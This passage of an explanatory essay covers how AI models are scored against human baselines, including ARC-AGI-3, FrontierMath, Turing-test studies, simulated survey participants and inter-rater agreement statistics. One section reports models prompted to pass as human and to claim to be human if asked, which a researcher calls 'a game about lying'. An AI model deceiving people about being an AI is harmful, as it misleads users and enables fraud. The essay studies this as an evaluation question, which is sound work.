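# Evaluating AI models that outperform the people they are measured against

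## Four ways people serve as the yardstick

To evaluate an AI model, evaluators give it a set of tasks and score the results. A score means little by itself, so they usually rely on people to interpret it. They may have a group of people take the same test, ask people to grade the model's answers, or check those answers against labels that people wrote earlier. This worked well enough while models did worse than the people involved. Models now do better on a growing number of tests, and when they do, the score can no longer be assumed to mean what it did before.

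ARC-AGI-3 is a recent case. It is a set of small puzzle games, the latest in a series of reasoning tests that began in 2019. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so has to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, sets out the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten members of the public try each game. For each level the foundation takes the people who finished it, ranks them by how many actions they needed, and picks the one in the middle. Call that person's count $h$ and the model's count $a$. The model's score for the level is

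$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose $h$ is 20. A model that takes 200 actions scores 1%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 20 scores 100%. A model that takes 10 has a ratio of 2, but the formula cuts the ratio to 1.15, and a second cap holds the score for a whole game to 100%. The foundation sensibly wanted to keep a two-action exploit on one level from swamping all the other levels. As a result, the score measures how far a model falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them, except that a surplus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another.

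In March 2026 the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard scored 0.5%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for that model and found that it took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The 96% is best taken as approximate, because ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, as *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported. In December the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The newer model might need half as many actions as the older one or be barely different, and the two scores would look about the same either way.

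### What the people are there for

In ARC-AGI-3, people are competitors. They take the same test as the model, and their score is the human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) describes beating people as the field's prevailing paradigm, in language tests as much as in Go or StarCraft, and objects that this paradigm focuses on replacing people.

Evaluators can also measure how closely a machine imitates people. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Imitation matters in practice to researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents or experimental subjects, because they want the answers people would have given, including the mistakes.

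People also serve as the yardstick by supplying the answers a model is scored against. *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (Huyen, 2025) gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or not and the model's score is its agreement with those labels. This is much cheaper than having analysts review every prediction, but the labels include the analysts' errors. If the analysts wrongly flagged a purchase and the model clears it, the model's correct answer is marked wrong. Huyen concludes that experts stop being a gold standard on any task where the model surpasses them. People who rate a model's answers after the fact play much the same role as the analysts, and their errors cause the same problem.

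Last, people can be the audience. To measure how persuasive a chatbot is, an experimenter asks people for their opinion before and after they talk to it, and records how far the opinion moved. These people don't need to know the right answer or have any particular skill, because only their reactions are being measured. If the experimenter also has human persuaders talk to some of the listeners, people fill two roles at once, with some competing against the chatbot and others serving as the audience.

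### Matching people and beating them

How much it matters that a model has passed people depends on the kind of measure. On a more-is-better measure, the human score is only one point on the scale, and any score above it is an improvement. A model can score too high on a matching measure, because the best score is the one people get.

Take a test from psychology that gives a person one minute to say words beginning with a given letter. People manage about 17. Three imaginary models take it:

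| | Words in a minute | Lead over people (more is better) | Distance from people (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | −5 | 5 |
| Model B | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 40 | +23 | 23 |

As a test of verbal fluency, this is a more-is-better measure, so C wins easily with a score above the human level of 17. The same test becomes a matching measure when it is used to judge how well a model can stand in for a person. B is then perfect, and C does worse than A, which never reached the human level, because C's score is further from 17.

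*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used people as a target to match. The human participants averaged 16.89 correct words, and the researchers told each simulated participant how many words the real one had produced. They accepted a model set-up if its counts were off by no more than 1.69 on average, a tenth of the human mean. Of 45 set-ups, 33 passed. The other 12 all produced too many words, and the worst, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, was off by 57.

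A simulation of people can also fail by answering more accurately than people would. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), researchers asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newer models, most of the participants gave the correct answer, 660 degrees. The target can also be the spread of people's answers rather than their average. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) divides the spread of simulated answers by the spread of real ones, so the ideal ratio is 1, and 1.3 would be as wrong as 0.7. Simulations given only demographic facts reached 0.70, and adding survey answers and interviews raised the ratio to 0.87.

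The two kinds of measure can even move in opposite directions during the training of a single model. A language model assigns a probability $p$ to each next word, and the word's surprisal is $-\log p$. People read high-surprisal words more slowly, and for some years researchers found that better models gave surprisals that fitted reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that for most models the fit peaks after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. After that, the models keep getting better at predicting text, but their surprisals fit reading times less well. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes an explanation. Using eye-tracking records from 470 readers, it found that reading times follow simple statistics, such as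 how often a word comes after the one before it, and that models fit best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resemble those statistics. This evidence is correlational, so the explanation could be wrong, but many studies have found the reversal.

Agreement with human labels is a matching measure, because a model gets the top score by doing exactly what the labellers did. It is easy to mistake for a more-is-better measure because it runs from 0 to 100% and everyone wants it high. Alignment, the question of whether a model behaves as people intend, seems to need both kinds of measure. Nobody would want a model to stop improving at honesty once it was as honest as the average person. But in understanding what its users want, going beyond the users is not obviously an improvement.

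### Which humans?

"Human level" sounds like one number. In practice the evaluator chooses it, mostly by deciding whom to test and how.

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI, and the winning team got $1,000. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems, and that 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, the leading model on the benchmark at the time, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

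Neither comparison is quite fair. The 35% figure allows people eight attempts and the model only one, and the 19% figure comes from teams that each lacked experts in some field. Epoch also reweighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which raised the human figures from 19% to about 30% and from 35% to about 52%. The same reweighting would have given the model 37%, but it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark, and Epoch doubted that the adjustment was sound.

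ARC-AGI-3 involves a similar choice. When the foundation says humans can solve all of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Its baseline for a level excludes everyone who got stuck. Someone picked at random from the ten might well fall short of this "human" standard.

The way evaluators combine people's answers can matter as much as who the people are. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems had outscored people on six of them. The human score was the average of the individual annotators' scores on one test, but came from a majority vote, usually of five people, on most of the others. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote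 is right 94% of the time, so the same people can score 80% or 94% depending on the method. Annotators' pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low wage explains part of the gap between people and systems on the test where annotators earned the least. On almost all the tests, people also answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems, in one case just 3%.

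Tools further complicate the comparison. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where AI systems build and improve AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task as a baseline. They could use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the competing system. The better of the two people beat the system on most tasks. This result compares a person using Opus with Opus working alone, which is useful but isn't what most readers will take "human baseline" to mean. The software around the model matters just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software that connects a model to the game) that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, it scored 62.7%.

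Definitions vary just as widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines a human-level system as roughly as good as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence as better than large groups of experts at virtually everything. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, under the same conditions as the model. That sample seems right for memory or attention, but it would probably do little better than guessing on graduate-level physics. Any group's results also go out of date. Some benchmarks, for example, still use a fixed set of forecasts collected once from a panel of superforecasters.

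### How evaluators have handled it

In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew a checklist from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and applied it to 113 published human baselines for foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. The conference version, *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), covers 115. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, which weakens many claims of superhuman performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the main faults that such reviews have found: evaluators used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people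 and models different test items, and reported no uncertainty.

That last fault matters most when the model is close to the human level. At the MIT competition, o4-mini solved 5 of 23 problems. A standard 95% interval around that result runs from about 10% to 42%, which includes both the average team's score and the combined score of all the teams.

Wei and colleagues recommend more care in designing, running and reporting the baseline, with their checklist as a guide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had, along with any important difference between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such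 as the results of earlier models. Developers will probably use this provision more often as models improve.

### Where percentiles and ranks run out

Even a well-run baseline has a ceiling. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting, for each of ten mental faculties, the percentage of the human sample that a model outperforms. This is more informative than a comparison with the average, but the figure can't rise any further once a model has outperformed everyone in the sample. They acknowledge part of this problem, writing that even a model at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. Requiring the model to beat the best person in the sample would be stricter, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum also depends on the sample size, so testing fewer people makes it easier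 for a model to count as superhuman. The best of ten people drawn at random sits, on average, at about the 91st percentile of the population, and the best of a thousand at about the 99.9th.

Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale to distinguish between very hard problems. If a fraction $p$ of the world's population can solve a problem, its level is $-\log_B p$. With $B$ set to 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. To estimate $p$ for the whole world, they have a language model extrapolate from the groups that took the test, which is a large step for a scale to depend on. This scale also has an upper limit, because a problem that only one of the world's eight billion people can solve is just below level 10, and a problem that nobody can solve has no level.

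Ranks bring troubles of their own. Tan, Chin and Zhang (2026), in *AGENTGA*, tested a system that writes data-science code on 16 past contests from Kaggle, a site where teams compete to build the best predictive model. Their headline measure is "Exceeds % of Human", defined as

$$100\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)$$

for rank $r$ among $N$ teams, and the system averaged 71.13%. In one contest its score went from 0.87862 to 0.87898. That tiny gain took it from 123rd place to 18th, and from 93.56% to 99.06%. Earlier in the same run a gain seven times as large had been worth only about ten points. Near the top the teams stood so close together that a small step passed a hundred of them, and where teams are sparse a big step may pass hardly any. Tan and colleagues therefore warn against reading the percentage as the size of an effect.

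They also warn against reading the percentage as a measure of human ability. The leaderboards mix serious competitors with casual entries and solutions produced with help from automated tools, in proportions that vary by contest. A system could raise its percentage by entering contests with weaker fields.

A rank is least informative when it is first place. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that plays an online strategy game. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings in the period studied, but its lead over the next player varied from 2.7 to 20.4 stars, the units of the game's ladder. Its record of 189 wins to 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best ever gives a better idea of the gap. Like a chess rating, though, that record comes from results against other players, and it is only useful if the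 opponent can still win sometimes.

What does a score above the human level mean? And what could replace people as competitors, as examples to imitate, as a source of answers and as an audience? Substitutes are easiest to imagine for competitors, since a later model can always play an earlier one, and hardest to imagine for alignment, where people's intentions are part of what is being measured.

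## Human-likeness: when the machine seems more human than people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, now known as the Turing test. In the version most researchers treat as standard, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at the same time, one a person and the other a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. When time runs out, the interrogator says which witness they think is the person. If interrogators can't reliably tell, the machine passes.

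This is a matching measure with a target of 50%, because an interrogator who can't tell the machine from the person will pick the machine as the human half the time. For decades machines scored so far below 50% that there was little reason to ask what a score above it would mean.

### A win rate of 73%

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw both chats side by side and had five minutes. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

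OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played under two sets of instructions. The short set told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some context, such as recent news. The long set added the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older model, had only the short set. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

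| System | Games in which interrogators took it for the human | Gap from 50%, in points | Interrogators right | Right if every verdict were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | +23 | 27% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | +6 | 44% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | −12 | 62% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | −14 | 64% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% | −27 | 77% | 23% |
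| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | −29 | 79% | 21% |

Call the figure in the second column the win rate, $w$. Interrogators identified the machine in the remaining $1-w$ of games. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona they managed this only 27% of the time, much worse than a coin toss, so anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. The better of the two policies, keeping the verdicts or reversing them, is right at a rate of

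$$\max(w,\,1-w)=0.5+|w-0.5|$$

A machine is therefore harder to tell from a person the closer $w$ is to 50%, from either side. By that standard, GPT-4.5 was almost as easy to distinguish as ELIZA, although judges usually mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. LLaMa was a better match than GPT-4.5 despite its lower win rate.

An ordinary interrogator couldn't benefit from reversing their verdicts, because they wouldn't know which way people err. But the error could be learned from one group of games and applied to another. Someone who noticed it in the undergraduates' games, where GPT-4.5 won 69%, and then reversed every verdict in the Prolific games would have been right in 111 of 147, or 76%. Reversing the verdicts on ELIZA would have given very poor results.

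Results from automated detectors confirm that the chats contained evidence that people missed or misread. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested various systems on 557 pairs of transcripts from these experiments, asking which chat in each pair had the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right 89% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 78%, against 55% for people. When the machine had a persona, accuracy fell to 40% for people and 59% for Opus, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. Reversing people's answers on those pairs would have given 60%, about the same as Opus. The detectors had an advantage, because they are newer than the models they were detecting and may have been trained on such models' output.

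Jones and Bergen think a model can win more than 50% of the time and still be indistinguishable from people, because people also differ in how human they seem. If two people played each other, one of them might well win most of the time. GPT-4.5 would then be like an unusually convincing person. That could be right, but each participant was a witness in only four rounds, which is too few to show whether any one person wins 73% of the time. They also wonder whether the human witnesses would have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

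Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran a third study with 15-minute chats and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, and used the same persona. It won 89 of 150 games (59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 67%), only marginally above chance. The fall from 73% could come from the longer chats or the change of model. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison because it played in both studies. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% in five-minute chats to 56% in 15-minute chats, which hints that more time helps interrogators, though a difference of that size could easily be chance.

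LLaMa's overall figure of 56% in the five-minute games can also be misleading, because it combines 45% among undergraduates with 65% among Prolific participants. One result is below 50% and the other above it, so the differences partly cancel out in the average.

### What interrogators go by

Turing expected interrogators to ask about things like arithmetic and chess. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61% and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. When explaining their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of language, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed, and some reported only a feeling.

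Interrogators did well when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI ought to know. Ignorance has become a sign of being human, so a model that shows everything it knows reveals that it is a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kind of mistakes a person would make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" where it once seemed to measure intelligence.

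Strictly speaking, the Turing test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of a machine. ELIZA got some of its votes as human because interrogators thought no AI would be so rude. A machine can seem more human than a person because the person in the other chat window is being themselves and may not match what the interrogator expects. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift as interrogators' ideas of people and machines change.

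How much people like something may also affect whether they judge it to be human. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones people had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people, most of whom had also named a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for a given picture if it was their favourite, after adjusting for each person's general tendency to give that answer. This was equally true of AI-generated favourites. It isn't clear whether people enjoy a picture more if they believe a person made it, take their enjoyment as evidence that a person did, or both. If enjoyment does influence the judgment, a model could raise its human-likeness score by becoming more pleasant to talk to, without writing any more like a person.

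### Finnish, speech and other targets

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a Turing test in Finnish to be harder for a language model, since models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people judged ChatGPT 5.2 against other participants. They wrote their own questions, at least three each, and took between 30 and 100 minutes. To limit their own influence, the researchers had the model write its persona prompt. They scored the final verdicts with an identification ratio:

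$$\text{IR}=\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}+\text{undecided}}$$

A value of 1 means every verdict was right, 0 means judges did no better than chance, and a negative value means they were wrong more often than right. With 17 verdicts right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, the ratio was 1/36, or about 0.03.

The model passed because the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. This criterion is easier to meet with fewer participants, because a small study can't detect a moderate difference. With 36 games, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would have been right about two times in three. Including ELIZA helped guard against this problem in the American experiments by showing that interrogators could detect a weak machine, but the Finnish experiment used only ChatGPT.

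The ratio varied with the reason judges gave for their decision. It was −0.35 when they relied on language, 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories or tastes, and 0.29 when they relied on what they knew of language models' abilities. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a mark of a human writer in 23 exchanges, and were right in 2 and wrong in 15. In earlier studies where people impersonated members of other groups, language had been the most reliable cue. The categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 39% of the exchanges, but some cues clearly helped judges while others misled them by about as much, which left the overall score near zero.

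Speech has been harder for machines. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners up to September 2025. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. The systems were close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said. Their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "um" or audible breath gave them away, as did their weak emotional expression and assistant-like manner. Newer speech systems may do better.

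Listeners with the most experience of AI were right 79% of the time, and those with the least were right 64% of the time. That fits with people learning to detect machines, but Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Perhaps people learn from experience what a synthetic voice sounds like but learn less about text.

The speech test also has a different target, because listeners judged one recording at a time. In a test like this, a system should be compared with how often listeners judge real people to be human, which was 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Li and colleagues instead treat a score above 50% as a sign that listeners can't tell a system from a person. An English-speaking system that scored 60% would pass that threshold but still score 27 percentage points lower than real people.

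In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) explain that Turing's own criterion was different again. In his game a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman answers honestly. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often as before. If the man fooled 30% of them, the machine would have to fool 30% too. The researchers revived the idea of a human impostor to test a system they had built to impersonate one of themselves from ten years of private messages. In 20 rounds against the real author, friends and colleagues picked the author 13 times. In 10 rounds where the system faced a friend who was also impersonating the author, they picked the system 7 times. Both results are compatible with guessing, so the design is more useful than the numbers. It tests whether the machine imitates someone better than another person could,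 which is fairer than requiring it to match the original.

### Simulated people who know too much

A model can pass a Turing test by imitating one person convincingly, but researchers who use models in place of study participants need to simulate a whole population, including the people who get things wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, from 2023, introduced the term "hyper-accuracy distortion" for simulated participants that are too accurate. Its experiment concerned the wisdom of crowds. In the classic example from 1907, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was off by 9 pounds although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. On five questions from a more recent human study, simulated crowds built on ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave median answers that were exactly right, and the middle half of the answers to each question were identical.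 Crowds with so little error can't show how individual errors cancel out. The researchers suspected that the distortion came from the training that makes models more truthful.

The distortion was still there three years and several generations of models later. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils to 750 reading questions. The pupils in the main comparison group got 69% right. Six language models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who may make mistakes, got between 96% and 98.5%. The paper compared the spread of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The divergence from the main group was 0.006 for a second group of pupils, 0.52 for random guessing, and 0.63 to 0.77 for the models. Random guessing was therefore closer to the pupils'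 distribution of scores than any of the models, and the stronger models tended to do worse than the weaker ones.

They then tried a fix based on children's limited working memory. The model reads the text, notes at most four facts, and then answers from its notes without access to the text. With Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, this cut the gap in average accuracy from 28 points to under 4, and the divergence from 0.68 to 0.09. Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well as keeping the most important ones, so the improvement seems to come from limiting how much the model remembers. It doesn't show that the model reads as a child does.

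Even then, the questions that were hard for the repaired simulation were often not the ones that were hard for real pupils. Its success rate on each question correlated with the real pupils' at 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Another version, which noted two facts relevant to each question, raised the correlation to 0.46 but was still 24 points too accurate. Balog and Bakken also tried a much simpler way to fix the average, turning correct answers into wrong ones at random until the score fell to 69%. The average then matched exactly, but the correlation was close to zero.

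A simulation can match people's average score even if its scores are distributed differently or it gets different items wrong. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a similar problem in simulations of business-decision experiments, where models often reproduced the effect that the original study had tested for but not the distribution of people's responses. Researchers who report how closely a simulation resembles people should therefore also give the distribution of scores and show which items the simulated people get wrong. They should also say whether the simulation scored above or below people, because an absolute gap of 4 points from the pupils' 69% could mean 73% or 65%, which call for opposite corrections.

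Giving a model more information about the person it simulates helps only in part. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations of particular people still tended to show perfect knowledge and choose the more rational answer. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, each of these simulations drew on more than 500 of the person's own survey answers, yet across 164 outcomes its responses correlated only 0.20 with that person's. The kind of information may matter more than the amount. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from those of matched people unless the model started from realistic initial views.

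The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models make worse simulations. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils on whom teachers practise. Each had a profile listing what the pupil knew and which misconceptions to keep. In 130 conversations, all chosen because the simulation had broken its profile at least once, the most common fault was showing too much knowledge. The study then tested several models in the same situations, and the more capable ones generally broke the profile less often, the reverse of the Norwegian result. This is probably because these models had an explicit list to follow, and stronger models are better at following instructions, whereas the Norwegian prompt left models to work out what a ten-year-old can't do.

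More reasoning didn't help in the same way. GPT-5.5 broke character slightly more often in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none. Conversation itself also made lapses more likely. On subtraction problems, GPT-5.3-chat repeated its earlier lapses 62% of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 88% when given the question after the original dialogue. A test of single questions would therefore have considerably overstated how faithful it was.

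Excess knowledge may also partly explain why, as Oh and others found, language models became worse at predicting reading times as they became better at predicting text. Suppose a passage is about a minor historical figure. A model that has read about him might give his surname a probability of 1/2, for a surprisal of 1 bit. Someone who had never heard of him might give it 1/1000, or about 10 bits, and would slow down at the name, where the model predicts no delay. This is compatible with the explanation in Michaelov and Levy's eye-tracking work that reading times follow simple word statistics.

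Other fixes concern how models are trained. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) observes that models given only their initial training on text make many typical human mistakes, though usually less often than people do. It proposes adding a second model that estimates the probability that someone with a given background would know a fact, and lets the first model use the fact only with that probability. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards a model in training for passing as the person it simulates, and human judges found the result more lifelike than the original model. This kind of reward needs a ceiling, because if it kept rising with the win rate, training would push the model past 50% and towards whatever judges imagine people are like.

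### When likeness is the wrong goal

All these repairs make sense only if the model should copy people. A simulated pupil should, since a teacher can't practise correcting a misconception that the pupil doesn't have. But *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* points out that some distortions are welcome, and gives the example of a teacher who would prefer a model with less gender bias than the text it learned from. Having less bias could make the model a bad simulation of the public but a better assistant.

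Another complication is that a machine passes the Turing test by deceiving someone. Jones told UC San Diego that for the models it is "a game about lying", and that they seem to be very good at it. To someone worried about fraud, GPT-4.5's 73% measures how well the model can impersonate people, not how close it came to matching them, and a higher score means greater danger.

These results are much weaker evidence of whether a model is inclined to deceive. The models in these experiments were instructed to pass as human, and the prompt in the Finnish study explicitly told ChatGPT to say it was human if asked. Admitting to being an AI is the right answer for most chatbot users, but Jones and Bergen remark that it is one of the trivial reasons a language model would fail with no prompt at all.

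## Agreement with human raters

Most tests measure whether a model's answers match the ones people gave, not whether the model seems human. People give their answers either as labels written in advance or as grades awarded afterwards. The simplest score of this kind is raw agreement, the share of items on which two sets of answers are the same. Researchers usually judge a model's agreement with people by comparing it with inter-rater agreement, which is how well the people agree with each other.

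Suppose three raters decide, yes or no, whether a chatbot's reply contains a factual error. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 82% of replies, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%.

Some of that agreement would come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement two people would reach if they guessed at random while each still said yes as often as they actually do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If half the replies contain an error, each rater says yes half the time, so $P_e$ is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

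Now suppose that only 5% of the replies contain an error. The raters are as accurate as before and still agree on 82% of items, but each says yes 14% of the time, mostly by mistake. Two people guessing yes at that rate would agree on 76% of items, so kappa falls to 0.25. By a common convention, the three raters' agreement has dropped from "substantial" to "fair".

In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators sorted benchmark questions into two categories. In one language, pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 89% of the questions, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.88 for the same labels. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of where raters disagree.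 Raw agreement is worth publishing too, since a low kappa can come from careless raters or from a rare label.

### Agreement as a ceiling

If people agree on only 82% of items, it seems unreasonable to expect more of a model. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, a study of software that sorts tweets by sentiment, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators is roughly the upper bound on a classifier's performance. The idea is attractive partly because developers would know when to stop, since there would be nothing left to gain once a classifier agreed with the annotators as well as they agree with each other.

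The table adds three models to the example with the three raters.

| | Correct answers | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as good as one rater, with independent errors | 90% | 82% | 87.8% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Model that copies the majority | 97.2% | 91% | 100% |

A perfect model disagrees with a rater only when the rater is wrong, so it agrees with each rater 90% of the time, which is above the supposed ceiling of 82%, the rate at which the raters agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) confirmed with a large set of simulations that a model can beat inter-rater agreement, and that this is especially likely when the annotators are noisy and apply different criteria.

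*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still uses the idea of an agreement ceiling. It reviews research on LLM judges, which are language models that grade the outputs of other models, and concludes that good judges are "at or above" this ceiling in subjective domains, although a level that judges can exceed is not a ceiling.

Imperfect labels do limit the score a model can get by being right. The majority of the three raters is right on 97.2% of items, so a model that is always right scores 97.2%. To score higher, a model has to make some of the majority's mistakes. The model in the bottom row makes the same mistakes as the majority, and it beats the perfect model on both measures of agreement despite being wrong on 2.8% of items. A developer who chose between the two by these scores would pick the worse model.

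Raters' mistakes hardly matter while models are weak, because a model that goes from 60% to 80% correct will almost always agree more with the raters as well. They become a problem when models approach the highest score a dataset can support. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) suggests estimating that limit by simulating both the truth and the raters' mistakes. A classifier that scores higher than a reasonable model of a human may only have learned the noise in the labels. The paper applied this method to a common dataset for detecting controversial topics and concluded that researchers had exhausted it and would need more labelled data to tell the best techniques apart.

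### Proving that a model beats the raters

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) presents a method for showing that a model is more accurate than the average rater even when nobody knows the correct answers. The method calculates the highest accuracy the raters could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's figure is higher, the model must be more accurate than the average rater, provided two assumptions hold.

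The limit on the raters comes from the fact that two people who are both right must agree. They therefore agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that when one rater is right, the other is no less likely to be right than usual. This is plausible, because easy items are easy for everyone. It follows that two raters are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, and averaging over all pairs of the $K$ raters gives

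$$\text{average rater accuracy}\ \le\ U=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the label that rater $i$ gives. The sum includes each rater paired with themselves, which counts as 100% agreement. Three raters make nine pairs, three of them at 100% and six at 82%. The mean is 88% and its square root is 93.8%, safely above the true accuracy of 90%. Without the self-pairs the result would be 90.6%, which is closer, but this version is an approximation and can come out too low if some raters are much better than others.

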